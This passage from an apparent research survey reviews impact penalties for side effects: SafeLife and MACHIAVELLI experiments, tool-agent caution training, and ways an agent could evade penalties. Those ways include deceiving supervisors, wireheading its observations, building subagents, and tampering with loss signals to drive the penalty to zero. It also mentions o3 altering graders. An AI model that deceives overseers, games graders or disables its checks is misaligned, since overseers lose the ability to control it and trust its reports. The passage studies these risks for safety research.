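| Yes | 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
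| Yes | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| Yes | 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

In levels without spawners, the penalty reduced the damage but also modestly reduced performance. In levels with spawners, a weight of 0.5 made the agent destroy almost all the newly generated yellow patterns, because each new cell departed from the starting state. This is the same interference seen in the sushi grid. (A yellow score of about 0.1 occurs by chance even if the agent touches nothing.) The average run grew from 131 steps to 988, close to the limit of 1,000. At a weight of 1.5, the agent did almost none of its task. On levels where it only had to reach an exit, a weight of just 0.1 cut the share it finished from 64% to 6.7% and did not protect the green patterns at all.

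Turner and colleagues tested AUP in SafeLife in 2020. Their agent moved at random for 100,000 steps while a network learned to compress its view into the single auxiliary reward. It spent the next million steps learning Q-values for that reward, and the last 3.9 million learning its task under the penalty. The comparison agent used the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | AUP's side effects, relative to no penalty | AUP's reward, relative to no penalty |
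|---|---|---|
| Make patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Make patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Make patterns, with spawners | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

Agents with the simple starting-state penalty protected green patterns better than AUP agents in two of the tasks without spawners, but they earned less reward. In tasks with spawners, they usually earned no reward.

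Surprisingly, a penalty could raise the task reward. Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty happened to guide the learning process. If so, the gain depends on the learner being imperfect, since a penalty could not raise the task reward of an agent that already earned the maximum.

The main comparison tested each agent on the eight levels it had trained on. In a further test, every episode took place in a new level, and even the worst AUP setting caused fewer side effects than the agent without a penalty. Raising the penalty weight far enough made the agent stop moving. AUP with a random auxiliary reward instead of the learned one worked well only in the levels with spawners, where it cut side effects by 48%. These results are still good evidence that AUP can reduce ordinary side effects in a complicated world without being told which cells people care about.

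SafeLife's agent had little opportunity to evade the penalty. None of its actions could alter how it observed the grid, and its network runs outside the grid, where no pattern can change it. This makes the agent dualistic, unlike Orseau and Ring's agent, which consisted of cells.

It is less clear whether the agent could build another agent. The Game of Life allows patterns that travel and patterns that keep producing others, so an agent might in principle leave behind a machine that continues its work. Wainwright and Eckersley note that complex structures are fragile and extremely unlikely to arise by chance. The results contain no evidence that an agent built such a machine.

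SafeLife does have one feature that a test of evasion needs, a side-effect score that depends on the actual cells and not on the penalty. An agent that destroyed green patterns while keeping its penalty low would still have scored badly.

### What a test of evasion would need

Schimpf and Fluri, in *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, argue without experiments of their own that the leading penalties assume a fully visible world and need a warm-up period before they work. They grant that AUP may not need a fully visible world if the agent can learn Q-values from what it does see. In SafeLife, the AUP agent acted for 1.1 million steps before the penalty applied. That is harmless in a game, but in a real kitchen or power station the agent could do the damage the penalty is meant to prevent during the warm-up.

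Researchers have described harder cases in words, and several of them involve people who can be deceived:

- An AI gets one task a day from its supervisor. One evening it predicts that tomorrow's task will change the whole world, such as starting an ice age. It could keep its impact low by manipulating the supervisor into asking it to set the table instead.
- An AI paints a car pink, as its owner asked. The owner would then tell others about the new colour, so the AI could reduce its impact by tricking the owner into not noticing.
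- An AI has a penalty that ignores changes made by people. It could persuade people to build the dangerous machines that it would be penalised for building itself.

The desired behaviour in the first case is debatable and depends on whether the designers trust the supervisor or the impact measure more. A case from the AI researcher Adam Gleave involves no deception and tests the stepwise baseline. An AI has built a nuclear power plant but has not yet added its safety features. If the AI now does nothing, the plant will release radiation, so the measure counts adding the safety features as a large impact.

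People play a larger part in these cases than in the grids, where they were little more than moving obstacles. The cases still don't include an agent that alters its own sensors, builds a second agent or changes itself, although environments for all three already exist.

| Way to evade a penalty | Existing environment | Did it include an impact penalty? |
|---|---|---|
| Altering observations | Leike and colleagues' garden, where a bucket over the agent's head makes every tomato plant look watered | No |
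| Changing itself | Leike and colleagues' grid with a flask of whisky, which makes the agent act at random most of the time | No |
| Building another agent | Armstrong's grid with the blue and red buttons | Yes, but Armstrong calculated the results and trained no agent |

In the garden, both agents tested by Leike and colleagues learned to use the bucket instead of watering the plants. In the other grid, the whisky is worth 5 points and a gold coin is worth 50, but an agent that drinks takes much longer to reach the coin. An agent that used Q-learning drank the whisky, but a variant that learned from its actual behavior avoided it.

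Q-learning values each state as if the agent will act optimally from then on, which a drunk agent can't do. AUP's auxiliary Q-values rest on the same assumption, so they would probably change little when the agent drinks, even though it loses most of its control over its own actions.

Observational wireheading would be easy to test directly. A designer could put the bucket into the box grid, calculate the penalty from what the agent sees, and score the agent on the box's real position. If a trained agent put on the bucket and then pushed the box into the corner, its penalty would be low and its score bad. None of the experiments with grids or SafeLife combined a penalty with this kind of opportunity to evade it.

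The existing tests also cover only minor damage. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* proposes a scale for measuring harm. The top is the value of the world if nobody deploys the agent, and the bottom is the value of a world that bears no relation to what people want. Suppose those values are 100 and 0. A robot that breaks a vase might lower the value to 99.9, which is 0.1% of the way down, while an outcome worth 20 is 80% of the way down. A penalty that prevents the smaller harm in a gridworld might not prevent the larger one.

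### AUP's formula with outside judges

In May 2026, Overman and Bayati applied their version of AUP's penalty to language models, with overseers' scores replacing the Q-values. The penalty for an action adds up how much each overseer's score for it differs from that overseer's score for a default action. The main model also rates each action, and the system picks the action for which this rating minus λ times the penalty is highest.

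Suppose the main model rates stealing a horse at 8 and the default action at 5, and the overseers' scores for the two differ by 6 points in total. With a penalty weight λ of 0.57, stealing scores 8 − 3.42 = 4.58, so the system picks the default. With λ = 0.49, stealing scores 5.06, so the system steals the horse. λ changes with the observed losses so that the long-run rate of harm approaches the target α.

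Overman and Bayati tested this on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-adventure games with labels for 13 kinds of unethical conduct, such as deception and stealing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, choosing from about five actions at each step. Five overseers, all running the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, judged harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The games have no null action, so the default was the action with the fewest violations. The table gives averages over ten runs of 100 steps in one game, *Hero of Kendrickstone*.

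| Method | Rate of avoidable violations | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the default action | 0.0% | 35.0 |
| Penalty, target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Penalty, target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Penalty, target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

With the 15% target, the penalty removed about two fifths of the violations without clearly reducing reward. The strictest target reduced the model's reward by over a quarter and still left violations slightly above the target, which Overman and Bayati attribute to the short runs. The zero in the first row is true by definition, because they counted only violations beyond the fewest available at that step.

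They also prove a guarantee. If the weight starts at zero, the average loss over *T* steps is at most

α + (λ̄/η + 1) / *T*

where η is the size of the adjustments and λ̄ is a weight high enough to make the system always pick the default. With α = 0.05, η = 0.1 and λ̄ = 1, the limit is 16% over 100 steps and about 5.1% over 10,000. The guarantee is therefore loose for short runs and tight for long ones.

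It rests on two assumptions that wireheading and embedded agency put in doubt, one of which is that the system observes its losses truthfully. Overman and Bayati show that random errors in the observed loss tend to average out, but errors caused by tampering are all in the same direction. If an agent made every loss read as 0, the weight would fall by ηα at each step. With η = 0.1 and α = 0.05, that is 0.005 per step, so a weight of 0.5 would reach 0 after 100 steps and the penalty would no longer apply. Some models do alter their graders, as o3 did in METR's tests, so this worry is more than theoretical.

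The other assumption is that the default action never causes a loss. In the games, both the default action and the measured loss depended on the same violation counts, which came from separate calls to Claude Sonnet 4.5. If these calls missed a violation, a harmful action could become the default, and the system would record no loss from it. Outside a game, a safe default may not exist, as with the idle driver on the winding road.

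The model could not exploit either weakness in the test because it could only choose from the listed actions. It could not reach the overseers or the violation counts, launch another agent or change its own program. Outside judges may have an advantage over attainable utility, because a judge that reads "build a robot that will take over the factory" can object to the plan even if the agent's own abilities would stay the same. That helps only if the description is accurate and the judge understands it.

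### Side effects of tool-using agents

Most other work from 2025 and 2026 on tool-using language models does not penalise measured change. *Task Success Is Not Enough* counts unauthorised changes after the agent has acted. Other systems restrict what an agent may do. Progent (2025) gives each tool call only the permissions it needs, and POLAR (2026) blocks calls that are hard to reverse. The pricing scheme for software agents is closer to an impact penalty, since it charges for side effects relative to a contractual null action.

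*Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) trains models on what their actions do. A label marks each tool in the simulated office as one that only computes something, reads data, makes a change the user can correct later, or does something irreversible. Sending an email counts as irreversible, since the recipient may already have read it. The labels lead to simple rules, such as asking the user before any irreversible call. A program replays the recorded calls and checks them against the rules, without a human or another model as judge.

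Before training, the small open model Qwen3-4B made 94 irreversible calls without confirmation in 498 office tasks, and it changed unrelated items in 10% of the tasks. After training on examples of correct behaviour, it broke no rules on tasks of the same kind. On harder office tasks, violations fell from 0.15 per task to about 0.003.

The caution did not carry over well to new tools. In an online shop that the models had never seen, the untrained model made 7 unconfirmed irreversible calls in 547 tasks, while two trained versions made 24 and 37. When the task was to buy an item, the trained models often paid without asking. Kovalenko and Redchych explain that the models had learned to associate asking with particular tool names. Putting the labels into the tool descriptions and renaming some tools during training lowered the count only to 19.

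They also tried training that makes specific bad calls less likely, which resembles an impact penalty but targets listed mistakes rather than change in general. Two such methods lowered success in the shop by 12 and 21 percentage points compared with further training on good examples alone. A third, which contrasts a good response with a bad one, cut unconfirmed irreversible calls from 24 to 5, but success fell by 17 points. As with impact penalties, more caution often reduced useful work.

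The models had no way to evade the checks, because they could only call the listed tools and could not edit the record of calls. The method also depends on every tool having a fixed effect that someone can describe in advance. A tool that runs arbitrary code or starts another agent has no fixed effect, and an agent would need that kind of tool to build a subagent.
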